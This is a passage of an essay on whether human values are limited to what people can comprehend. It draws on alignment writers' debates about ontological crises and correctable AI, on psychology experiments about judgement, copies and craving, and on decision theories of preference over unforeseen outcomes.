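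Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* recommends a different default. When something you value turns out to be made of something else, you should feel about the components as you felt about the original thing. Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the outside world to be warm, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some of the species despair, thinking there is "really" no heat. Others picture tiny balls flying about, notice that the picture doesn't feel warm, and refuse to believe the scientists.

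Yudkowsky thinks both reactions are mistakes. Emotions attach to the simple picture of the world that people are born with, so a picture of whizzing balls doesn't move them. The water in the bath is still warm, and its warmth is the motion of its particles, much as a sock is threads woven together. He thinks people should go on valuing warmth and remember, when they think about the particles, that this motion is the warmth they value.

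If the species had a false theory, it has a further option. Suppose its members had decided that heat was a fluid called caloric and that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn that no such fluid exists, they could look for the thing most like it, perhaps electricity. Or they could return to the feelings they had about warmth before the theory and attach those to the motion of particles. Yudkowsky finds returning to the earlier feelings more appealing in this case, and says the same about someone who based morality on God's commands and then stopped believing in God.

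Both sides can explain this case. A believer in provisional values will say that the species valued warmth all along but was wrong about what it was. A defender of the reduction will say that the species valued the familiar features of warmth, like melting ice and comfortable baths, and that the fluid was never part of the value. The species should do the same thing on either account, because the features of heat all have the same explanation. Yudkowsky points out that the rescue would be more complicated if the species had also counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as warmth. It might then value two physical things, or it might decide that it had never cared about one of them.

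Yudkowsky also presents the rescue as advice about how to respond, not a prediction that people will respond this way. An agent that valued the motion of particles would be consistent, but so would an agent that had stopped caring about warmth. A confused person can't work out from logic and physics alone which of these to become. This is a problem for provisional values, because learning more cannot always fill in their content. TsviBT accepts something similar in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, where a list of statements about agents includes the claim that an agent whose values refer ambiguously must choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and so must choose its values. But the more a person has to choose, the less it seems that their value was already about one particular thing.

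### The self after physics

Heat is an easy case, as Yudkowsky intended. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Dai, 2012) looks at harder ones. It starts with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose model of the world contains coins, sofas and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because, like de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent, it can no longer apply its goal.

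Dai suggests that people are in a similar position. In everyday thinking, people divide the world into themselves, other people and dumb matter, and treat each as basic. To be selfish, a person only has to treat the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. Physics describes particles, none of which carries this label, and it doesn't assign each person a number for how much pain they are in.

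Suppose a man called Ravi wants to be alive next year. He learns from physics that his body is a collection of atoms and will have exchanged many of them by then. If he follows Yudkowsky's advice, he will conclude that he consists of the processes in his body and brain, and go on wanting them to continue. This causes him no trouble, because everything he associates with being himself will still belong to one person, who will have his body, memories, plans and name.

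Suppose a machine could record every detail of Ravi's body, destroy it and build two exact copies. Each copy would remember being Ravi and intend to finish the book he was reading, but they couldn't both be the one person he used to be. Ravi's old picture of the world has a state in which he is alive and a state in which he is dead, and neither is obviously the right translation for a world with two of him. De Blanc's method would probably match that world with the state in which he is alive, if either copy would see and do what Ravi would have seen and done, but Ravi might still refuse to step into the machine.

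According to the reduction, Ravi's wish to survive was a wish for specific things he could comprehend, such as finishing the book and seeing his children again. The machine separates those things from the survival of his body, and he has to decide how much he cares about each. Beyond that, there may be no answer to whether he survives. The restriction claim covers only present values in normal circumstances, so it does not require a prediction about Ravi.

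On the opposing view, Ravi doesn't know whether he will survive, and he cares about the answer more than about any feature he could list. Many people who think about such machines do feel that they are missing a fact. But the comparison with gold is weak here. A chemist could show the woman in 1700 what her samples had in common and the lookalike lacked. Nobody has shown that a self has a hidden structure that would settle whether one of the copies is Ravi, or that friendship or fun has a hidden structure either. Putnam's argument supports provisional values most strongly for natural kinds, and more weakly the closer we get to the things TsviBT was talking about. Burge's argument extends further because it relies on a community's experts instead of a hidden structure, but no community has experts on the self to whom Ravi would defer as the patient defers to his doctor.

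Dai thinks people never carry out the translation in practice. They keep the everyday picture and their old values, and use physics for particular predictions. He calls this rather clever, because they do not have to decide which movements of particles count as pain, or as oneself. He doubts it would keep working in a future with many copies of a person, or with minds that merge. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) makes a related point about AI systems, which do not need the human idea of a separate self but may acquire it from the people who shape them.

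Dai also considers the possibility that no principled translation exists, since evolution put together our picture of the world with little regard for consistency. In that case, some provisional values would have no content to discover, however much people learned. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the standard human example of such a crisis, a believer's loss of faith in God. Dai thinks this is fairly mild, since selves, other people and matter remain much as they were without the gods. So the crises people are known to have come through are weak evidence of how they would handle a severe one.

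### How much a limited AI needs

In the exchange under the April post, Q Home replied that TsviBT had "an overly demanding definition" of value, which alignment researchers don't need for many of their problems. That definition resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Q Home did not try to show that provisional values are impossible, but has a more modest aim, an AI that carries out limited tasks and lets people correct it. Q Home thinks such an AI could protect people from death or brainwashing without a subtle definition of a human being or of brainwashing. Q Home added that even extrapolated values would depend to an important extent on what people can comprehend.

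In reply to a different commenter, Q Home noted that some knowledge changes people's values. This is a fair challenge to TsviBT. A young man who joins the army to serve his country and leaves it a pacifist may have discovered what serving his country involves, or he may have come to care about something else. Believers in provisional values need a way to tell these apart. TsviBT's account of deep wanting offers a partial test, which is whether the person used what they learned to pursue the original aim, but the pacifist could say that he did or that he didn't.

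TsviBT replied that the modest aim doesn't avoid the difficulty. An AI able to kill everyone would have to do "a bunch of truly novel thinking", and people's values would have to connect with that thinking somehow, which they could do only if they could survive a change of ontology. In support, TsviBT cited a passage from *A hermeneutic net for agency* about training a second system to report what an AI knows. People can check a report about where the cheese is in a maze by looking, but they can't check reports about things they don't know how to evaluate. At some point, a mind will have to direct ideas that are alien to humanity towards ends that people like.

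Suppose an AI proposes a treatment for dementia that works by a process people have no concepts for. After treatment, the patients can speak and recognise their families again, and every question people know how to ask about them has a reassuring answer. If people care only about features they now understand, they have nothing left to worry about. But if they care about the patients themselves, they still have reason to worry, because the process might have damaged something they would mind losing once they understood it. An AI that tracked only the familiar features would not protect it.

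The rejoinder depends on the premise about novel thinking, which TsviBT called controversial. An AI that moves boxes or paints cars may never need an idea that people lack, so Q Home's narrower notion of value could well be enough for it. But if an AI does need such ideas, it is not enough that people's present values are comprehensible, because the danger lies in what the new ideas reveal about the things people value.

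Both writers want an AI that people can correct, but for different reasons. TsviBT concludes in *Human wanting* that an AI must be correctable in every respect because what people want is unfinished. In TsviBT's view, the AI should even let people make a correction that it recognises would ruin its correctability, after warning them. Q Home thinks that current human values are enough to define correctability, and TsviBT replied by asking how that could be.

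## Whether liking something without understanding it refutes the claim

In the comments under *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, used food to argue against the restriction claim. Manheim wrote that people kept choosing the foods they liked more and trying new ones, and that cooking gradually improved. They did this without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain works, so they seem to have pursued a goal they didn't comprehend.

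Food is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because people can understand how it behaves. A cook knows that some salt improves a soup, too much ruins it, and burnt garlic is bitter. The cook therefore comprehends soup in Q Home's behavioural sense, much as the caveman comprehends his spear.

Music is harder to explain in this way. A composer can spoil a tune by changing one note, and usually has to hear the new version to find out. Many people love beautiful music for its own sake, but nobody can reliably predict which new tunes will be beautiful. So people commonly care about the beauty of music without understanding what creates or destroys it.

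Q Home concedes much of this. Judging that a film is good, that a song is beautiful or that a being is conscious depends on what Q Home calls "inscrutable brain machinery", which may be far more complex than anything people can reason through. In the post's appendix, Q Home admits that this contradicts one of the post's main ideas, that a few fairly simple mathematical properties determine how easy a thing is to comprehend. Q Home doesn't think the contradiction is fatal, and gave Manheim several replies.

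### Whether tasting is a kind of comprehending

Q Home points out that people can care about the taste of strawberries without knowing any chemistry. This answers half of the objection. The other half is that someone who wants a tasty meal also doesn't know what makes her brain find it tasty.

Q Home also divides enjoyment into easier and harder parts. Even in the Stone Age, people could comprehend how stimulating, addictive or new an experience was. They could also partly control this, for example by going hungry or without sleep. Whether an experience is good in some vaguer sense is a more complicated matter of taste, which Q Home thinks is based on simpler values.

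Q Home's most ambitious reply is that the brain processes that make judgements are themselves part of people's ability to comprehend. If you owned an oracle that solved a certain kind of problem, Q Home would count it as part of your problem-solving ability, even though you couldn't see how it worked. Similarly, the processes that take in the *Mona Lisa* and produce the judgement "this is beautiful" could count as part of your comprehension. You don't know how these processes work or everything about the judgements they would produce, but Q Home says Manheim never gave an example of a human value that depends on knowing either.

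Manheim rejected this, writing that "we just evaluate what we want locally using the machinery directly" and then make up fine-sounding reasons. For instance, a woman might say that she loves a song for its words, although she loved it before she could make them out.

The two writers agree on most of the facts. Both think people can tell whether they like a dish or a song but can't see how their brains reach the answer. They disagree about whether this ability counts as "comprehension", and Q Home said the dispute felt like an argument over definitions.

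The choice of definition still matters. If judging a thing counts as comprehending it, then people comprehend everything they react to, and no dish, song or painting could be a counterexample. Q Home could also no longer hope to measure comprehensibility by properties such as slow, smooth movement and a small number of parts, because these don't indicate which songs are beautiful. If judging doesn't count, the claim is more informative, but the beauty of music looks like an exception.

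The replacement test has a similar problem. A listener who can't say what she loves in a song can always list "I find it beautiful" as a feature. Like "being this very radio", this feature lets her pass the test no matter what she likes or how little she understands it.

Manheim defined values as what people actually pursue when they have the options. Q Home answered that the complexity of human cognition must then limit values, because cognition produces them. This is true, but the limit on what a brain can produce is different from the limit on what a person can comprehend. The complexity of the body also limits digestion, yet people digested food long before anyone understood how.

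Manheim also argued that being able to try some things in a range doesn't mean we know anything about the rest of it. Suppose someone tastes lemonade with one, two and three spoonfuls of sugar and rates the glasses 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. A straight line through these ratings predicts 9 for four spoonfuls and an impossible 13 for six, though lemonade that sweet would probably be sickly. Manheim expects simple predictions about human values to fail in the same way, and to get worse the further we go from what people have experienced.

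Q Home replied that an AI doesn't need such predictions if its job is only to leave human values undisturbed. People remember exact experiences poorly, enjoy very different ones, can't share anyone else's, and have little control over their own. Q Home concludes that respecting human values can't require much insight into the mechanisms behind experience. This may be right about an AI with a modest task, but it concerns how much the AI has to know, whereas Manheim's objection was about what people can care about.

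Manheim also cited as evidence that philosophers have spent millennia looking for a simple account of human values without agreeing on one. This is weak evidence against the restriction claim, because each of the things people value could be easy to understand even if no simple theory covered them all.

### What a number means on its own

Some experiments on judgement seem to favour Q Home, because participants largely ignored information they couldn't make sense of. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the rest saw only one.

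Read the Sequences, an online edition of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the average prices the students would pay. Those who saw both dictionaries offered $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Those who saw only one offered $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few students knew whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary was fairly weak evidence alone (p = 0.1), but the overall reversal was highly significant (p < 0.001).

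Hsee then showed that the effect depends on what people know. In another experiment, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had very little distortion (0.003%), and the other held 20 discs and had more distortion (0.01%). Hsee told everyone that less distortion means better sound. Half of the students also learned that most players range from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average prices:

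| Did students know the usual range of distortion? | How they saw the players | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one player and weren't told the range would pay more if it was the one that held more discs. Those who were told the range would pay more for the player that sounded better, whether they saw one player or both.

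In a third experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an imaginary foreign applicant to a university from 0 to 10 based on a single number, her score on an unfamiliar exam. When the students knew only that higher scores were better, the average rating rose from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they also knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30.

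The effect seems reliable. Hsee found the same kind of reversal when students set salaries for computer programmers. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, replicated Hsee's closely related finding that when each person sees only one gift, a $45 scarf is rated as more generous than a $55 coat.

These results are about how people judge a feature, so they don't show that people care about it only once they can grasp it. Hsee and colleagues assume from the start that people care about the feature and know which direction is better. They also point out that a person can understand a number perfectly and still not know how good it is. A traveller abroad knows exactly what $50 is, but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room there.

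The students understood what a dictionary entry is, so they could comprehend the number of entries in the sense relevant to Q Home. The restriction claim also allows people to care about distortion, because it covers anything they *could* comprehend, and one sentence of explanation was enough to make distortion clear. The experiments count against the stronger claim that people's choices reveal everything they care about, but Q Home doesn't make that claim.

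The replacement test can go wrong. Suppose we swapped a student's 20,000-entry dictionary for one with 10,000 entries and an identical cover, and the student never saw the two together. The student might well offer the same price for each, and we would wrongly conclude that the number of entries doesn't matter to them. So we should let people compare the original with its replacement, and tell them enough about the differences to judge them.

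### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People's concern for animals can seem just as insensitive to numbers. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory waterfowl, depending on the version of the questionnaire. The average offers were about $80, $78 and $88, respectively. If people valued each bird, the offers to save 200,000 should have been by far the largest.

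That comes to 4 cents a bird for the smallest number and less than a twentieth of a cent for the largest. One explanation is that people pictured a bird covered in oil and paid according to how the picture made them feel, and the number of birds hardly changed that feeling. In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) argue more generally that people take little account of quantity when they value things by feeling, and more when they value them by calculation.

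People can probably care about the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 deaths even if they can't feel it. Each shopper saw only one number, as the students with a single dictionary did, and may not have known whether 2,000 dead birds was many or few. Comparing separate groups might therefore lead us to think that the number doesn't matter to people. A direct comparison would probably show that it does, since hardly anyone would be indifferent between saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 at the same price. The number is also easy to comprehend in the behavioural sense, because the larger figure just means a hundred times as many dead birds.

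We should be careful about generalising from this study. Exxon hired the research group after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when it expected public authorities to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage. According to a foreword to the second edition, the company put no pressure on the researchers, but they knew their findings might end up in court. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of the wider evidence, argues that insensitivity to quantity is unlikely to be the rule in such surveys.

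Q Home gets more direct support from an experiment on poetry by the psychologist Paul Silvia, which a University of Glasgow handout summarises. People read two poems, and half of them got a clue to the meaning of the second. Those with the clue found that poem less confusing and more interesting than the first. So understanding can increase interest, which fits the idea that people are more likely to care about what is easier to comprehend. But this is a difference of degree, and it doesn't show that anyone who missed the meaning couldn't care about the poem.

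### Copies of loved things

If the reduction is true of everything people love, an exact copy should usually do as well as the original. The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this on young children in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). They showed the children a "copying machine", which was really a conjurer's cabinet where a hidden assistant placed a second object.

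Significant Objects (2010), a website about the value of everyday things, reports that the experiment had 43 children aged three to six. When the machine "copied" an ordinary toy, a stretchy man, 62% of the children chose the copy. They were much more reluctant when it was an object they were attached to, such as a blanket they slept with, and four refused to have theirs copied at all. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* says a quarter of the children refused and most of the others wanted the original back. If both figures are right, only about sixteen children faced this choice, so the percentages are rough.

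In a second study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. Hood and Bloom concluded that young children's attachment to individual things doesn't depend on any properties the children can perceive.

These children fail the replacement test if the list includes only how a thing looks, feels and smells. But the list can also include its history. A child knows that this blanket was in her bed last night and that the copy wasn't, just as the old woman knows that her radio belonged to her husband. The experiment therefore counts against a reduction to sensory features, but not against the restriction claim, because nothing about a blanket is hard for its owner to understand.

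The children may also have doubted that the machine made perfect copies. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. A child who thinks of a teddy bear as having a mind might expect the copy not to remember her. If so, we can't infer much from her refusal about whether she would accept a bear with all the same features.

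Hood has a further explanation, which would be more awkward for Q Home. In Boston Review, he writes that people intuitively believe in essences, underlying properties that make things what they are. A polystyrene cup seems interchangeable with any other until we learn that it was the last one Elvis Presley drank from. If fans care about an essence in the cup, they care about something no one can describe. But there is probably no such essence, in which case the story may be all there is for them to care about, as with Santa Claus.

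Adults feel much the same about art. In 1937 a buyer paid £1.8 million for *The Disciples at Emmaus*, believing Vermeer had painted it, and its value collapsed when it turned out to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren. *Art and authenticity* (2012), by George Newman and Paul Bloom, reports five experiments that used imaginary cases to study why originals matter so much. Jarrett (2012) describes two of them in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*.

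In one experiment, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and half read that the second artist had deliberately copied the first one's painting. The first group gave the paintings similar values, while the second group valued the copy much less than the original. Everyone knew that only one of each painting existed, so rarity can't explain the difference.

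In the other, 256 people read about someone making either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machines had done most of the work. This mattered far less for the furniture.

Newman and Bloom's participants cared about more than how the paintings looked, but the features that mattered to them, such as who had the idea and whose hands did the work, are easy to understand. If the list includes these features, the reduction fits the results well. It even explains why two independent paintings of the bridge had about the same value, since neither artist had copied the other. So this experiment supports Q Home more than it undermines it.

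A later experiment by Newman and others suggests that it can be hard to say when something counts as the same thing. According to the Yale Daily News, 37 people read about a man who cast an object in plastic and later had to make it again from the same mould. Some read that it was a tool, others that it was a work of art. The National Arts Program reports that people overwhelmingly thought the new tool was the same object as the old one, but the new sculpture was not. The mould, plastic and shape were the same in both cases. So when people want a thing to stay the same, what they want depends partly on what kind of thing they think it is.

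### Experiences without the world

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences they liked. Someone in it could seem to write a great novel or make a friend while floating in a tank. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. His argument counts against the idea that pleasant experiences are all people want from food, music and even friends.

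We can treat the experience machine as a replacement test in which the replacement for a real friend feels exactly like one. If people refuse to connect, they care about something their experience can't reveal. In a survey the philosopher Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of people refused.

But people may refuse because they prefer the life they are used to. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay connected. The share was 50% when they were told they were really rich artists in Monaco, and 87% when they were told they were really in prison. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, far more of them should have left. But those who stayed may also have preferred the life they were used to, so De Brigard's version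 has the same bias, this time toward staying in the machine.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. A small majority, 55%, favoured the machine. However, participants were judging a stranger's life, and people may accept things for a stranger that they would refuse for themselves.

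People appear to disagree about whether experiences are enough. For those who want a real friend, the reduction has to include being real as one of the friend's features. That idea is fairly easy to grasp, as most people understand the thought experiment after a few sentences. The surveys are therefore evidence against the view that people want only pleasant experiences, but they do not affect the restriction claim.

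### A sudden taste for salt

Manheim's objection becomes stronger if opaque brain processes can give something value before a creature has ever liked it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, produced such a case in rats. In the main experiment, 12 rats learned that when one metal lever appeared with a particular sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths through a tube. The rats found the solution disgusting. They turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever came before sugar water, which they liked, and a third predicted nothing.

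After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state none of them had been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared again, this time without any salt. The rats went to it at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still had no interest in the third lever, and their liking for the sugar lever hadn't changed. When their sodium levels recovered, they partly lost interest in the salt lever again.

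The rats could not have learned this attraction from experience, because every taste of the solution until then had been unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge explain it with a model in which the brain works out the value of a cue afresh each time it appears. If we leave out a term for events further in the future, the model says:

value now = learned value + log κ,

where κ stands for the current state of the brain's motivation system. In the state the rats were trained in, κ = 1. Suppose that the learned value of the lever is −2 and that the logarithm is to base 10. Normally the value is −2 + log 1 = −2, so the rat avoids the lever. If lack of sodium raises κ to 1,000, the value becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches.

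Evidence from the brain fits this account. In a separate group of 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that indicates recent activity in nerve cells. Fos increased most in rats that both lacked sodium and saw the lever. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a later study, found that the taste of salt normally made certain dopamine cells in rats less active. When the rats lacked sodium, the same taste made these cells more active than sugar did.

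People's tastes also vary with the state of their bodies. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives two examples: food tastes better when people are hungry, and warmth feels better when they are cold. Like the rats, a person who has never lacked sodium could not predict a craving for seawater. This supports Manheim's point that trying things in one situation doesn't tell us how we would judge them in another.

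The lever looked and sounded the same throughout and predicted the same taste, yet its value to the rats changed from negative to positive. No function *v* of the lever's features alone can give both values, so the rats seem to refute the reduction. But we can repair it by letting value also depend on the animal's state, just as a glass of water is worth more to someone who is thirsty. That state can change the lever's value without the rat knowing anything about sodium.

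The rats show that a creature can want something without being able to comprehend why. But the restriction claim is about what people care about, and the rats wanted a taste they knew well. Augustine could have made the same reply, since the rats were not wholly ignorant of salt. The experiment is more of a problem for Q Home's view that new values grow out of old ones, because the rats were drawn to the lever immediately, though they remembered the solution only as disgusting.

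It is also doubtful whether these rats valued the salt in the sense that matters here. In some earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium for the first time didn't work to get salt until they had tasted it again and found they now liked it. Robinson and Berridge infer that a cue can attract an animal immediately, while decisions based on remembered rewards require new experience. They put "wanting" in quotation marks for this reason, and suggest that people with an addiction may "want" a drug even when they know taking it will be unpleasant. Such a person may wish the craving would go away, and few of us would say they care about the drug for its own sake.

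## How decision theory treats preferences about what a person cannot describe

People sometimes have to weigh results that nobody has thought of yet, such as a possible unforeseen effect of a new medicine. Decision theorists, who study how a rational person's beliefs and desires should guide their choices, have worked out what it could mean to have a preference about such a result. The answer depends partly on what they assign utility to.

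### Utility for worlds and utility for propositions

On one approach, utility belongs to complete descriptions of how things turn out. In the theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person chooses between acts, and each act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that these outcomes have to be specific in every way that matters to the person. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too vague, because lemonade is better in hot weather. We have to add the weather, and then perhaps whether a friend who loves lemonade is there to share it. If anything at all might matter, each outcome becomes a complete history of the universe, and no human could hold even one of those in mind. (Wentworth's simplified agent avoids this, because its utility depends on latent variables in its own world-model.)

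Richard Jeffrey proposed an alternative to Savage's theory in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the main theorem behind it. In their theory, utility, which Jeffrey called desirability, attaches to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I will take an umbrella". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post comparing the two approaches, describes these as propositions that the agent can meaningfully entertain and thinks possible. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires a person to rank every combination of states and outcomes, including an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

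Jeffrey's central rule gives the desirability of "A or B" when A and B cannot both be true:

*U*(A or B) = [*P*(A) × *U*(A) + *P*(B) × *U*(B)] / [*P*(A) + *P*(B)].

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is. Suppose a woman's sister is expecting a baby. The woman thinks there is a 3% chance that the phone will ring tonight with news of the birth, which has a desirability of 10, and a 9% chance that it will ring with a wrong number, which has a desirability of −1. If these are the only calls she might get, the desirability of the phone ringing is

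(0.03 × 10 + 0.09 × −1) / (0.03 + 0.09) = 0.21 / 0.12 = 1.75.

If the phone rings, there is a one in four chance that the call is about the birth, so the value of the phone ringing is a quarter of the way up from the value of a wrong number to the value of the birth.

The desirability of 10 she gives the birth is itself an average over more specific possibilities, such as a boy or a girl, and an easy labour or a hard one. She can split these possibilities further, but she never has to specify a complete world. Her desirabilities only have to be consistent with each other at the level of detail she has thought about.

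### A goal that no program could compute

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) defends Jeffrey's approach against a strict version of the first approach, which he calls "reductive utility". The first of its three tenets is that a world is, more or less, a complete physical configuration of the universe. The second is that utility is a function of worlds, so the physical facts settle all questions of value. If the universe consists of quarks and a person values beauty, the person's utility function has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. The third is that a computer program, given a description of a world, could calculate its utility to any desired accuracy in finite time.

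Demski's counterexample to the third tenet is a task with a button. An agent gets 10 units of utility for pushing the button on any day, and −10 if it never pushes it. We can describe a world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 if it finds one. But if the string contains only zeros, the program will search forever and never print −10, because however many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1.

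In Jeffrey's framework the agent needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it revises as the days go by, and doesn't have to evaluate the whole string. Say it starts with a 50% chance of pushing today, 40% of pushing later and 10% of never pushing. The value of its situation is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If today passes without a push, the chance of never pushing doubles to 20%, and the value falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Pushing the button at once would give 10, so a sensible agent pushes it at once.

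Demski doesn't claim to have solved the paradox. If waiting has real benefits, an agent could keep coherently believing that it will eventually push the button, and never push it. A reviewer of the post doubted that anyone needs goals of this kind. The reviewer agreed that people's preferences should not have to change whenever physics does, but thought Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of how to achieve this, because someone still has to specify what language the propositions are in and how their desirabilities change with experience.

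Computing something and comprehending it are different abilities. A child could understand the button task, even though no program can compute its value from a description of the world. Conversely, a program can easily read the current state of the number generator in a video game, which the player cannot follow. Demski gives good reasons to think that people can have preferences without evaluating whole worlds, but it doesn't follow that they care only about what they can comprehend.

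### Thinkable propositions about unthinkable details

In contrasting the two views, Demski writes that "beliefs are for things you can think about". In Jeffrey's theory, desires are also limited to things a person can think about. The theory is therefore a precise version of the first premise in Q Home's logical argument, that a person must be able to consider something to have a preference about it.

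Jeffrey's theory restricts preferences to propositions a person can think of, but those propositions can be about things nobody can follow, such as a diamond's entanglements. This restriction therefore excludes as little as the weak sense of "comprehend" did.

The theory lets us state the restriction claim more exactly. A person who doesn't care whether a proposition is true gives the same desirability to the proposition and its negation. On Q Home's view, people should tend to do this for entanglements, setting aside any effects the entanglements have on things they can comprehend. Jeffrey's rules allow this, but they also allow someone to give a desirability of 100 to the entanglement and 0 to its absence, provided that their other desirabilities average out correctly. So the theory neither supports nor contradicts the behavioural version of the claim.

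It is also awkward for stating claims about intrinsic caring. The woman wants the phone to ring only because of the news it might bring, but her desirability for the ringing is the same kind of number as her desirability for the birth. Savage, by contrast, separates the outcomes people ultimately desire from the acts that lead to them. The approach closer to how people think is therefore less suited to expressing Q Home's claim about them.

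Even Jeffrey's theory requires more than a human mind can hold. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be split into finer ones, without end, and that the person has a preference between any two of them. The endless splitting is less demanding than it sounds, since we can always split "it rains" into "it rains and this coin would land heads" and "it rains and this coin would land tails". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most decision theorists require only that a person's actual preferences could be extended to a complete set without contradiction. The mathematics doesn't restrict the propositions to ones a human could entertain, so whoever applies the theory has to set that limit when choosing the propositions.

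### An outcome called "none of the above"

A person choosing between options usually starts with a list of what might happen. The list may be incomplete, and some people don't suspect this. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the example of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. It hadn't occurred to him that people would breed cobras to collect the money, and when some of the captive snakes escaped, the city had more cobras than before.

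In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø modelled people like the governor, who treat their list as complete until something surprises them. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) models people who suspect that something is missing. Such a person adds one more entry to the list, *x*, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, many, or none.

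Their main illustration is a choice between two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have used one for years, and the other is new and did better in trials. Each can succeed, fail, or do something nobody has foreseen (*x*), which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible states of the world. The patient can fully describe the four states that involve only success and failure, but not the five in which at least one medicine does *x*.

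Suppose the patient sees the choice like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Chance with the old medicine | Chance with the new medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 60% | 70% |
| Failure | 0 | 40% | 20% |
| None of the above | *u*(*x*) | 0% | 10% |

The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The new one has 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × *u*(*x*) = 7 + 0.1*u*(*x*). The patient should choose the new medicine if *u*(*x*) is above −10 and the old one if it is below. So if she chooses the old one, she regards the unknown as much worse than failure. Karni and Vierø interpret *u*(*x*) as a person's attitude toward the unknown, with low values for people who fear it and high values for people it excites.

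This inference requires knowing her probabilities, which she can reveal by betting. She might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one, which would make no sense if success and failure were the only outcomes she had in mind. Together, the two choices show that she is allowing for something she can't describe.

### A preference about the class and none between its members

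Suppose that, unknown to everyone, the new medicine makes some patients lose all interest in music and others lose their sense of direction. When the patient chooses, her list has a single entry that covers both effects. If *u*(*x*) = −20, she has a definite preference for avoiding whatever that entry may cover. But neither effect has its own number, so she has no preference between them.

Indifference would require this patient to have considered both effects and rated them equally, but she has rated neither. We can't find out her hidden opinion by asking her, because we would have to describe the effects, and then she would know about them.

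Karni and Vierø allow only some preferences about outcomes nobody has yet heard of. Someone can promise to give you whatever new outcome turns up, if one does, and can later keep that promise. But nobody could keep a promise to give you an unheard-of outcome in a situation where nothing new had happened. Karni and Vierø think it far-fetched that anyone could have preferences about promises of the second kind, so they leave them out. Their standard is whether people could settle the promise afterwards, regardless of how complicated the outcome is.

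However, a single number for everything unknown is too crude. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) describes two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. Someone prefers the first vaccine to none, and none to the second. These preferences look contradictory to an observer who classes both as "vaccine", but they are consistent if the person expects any surprise from the first to be good and any surprise from the second to be bad.

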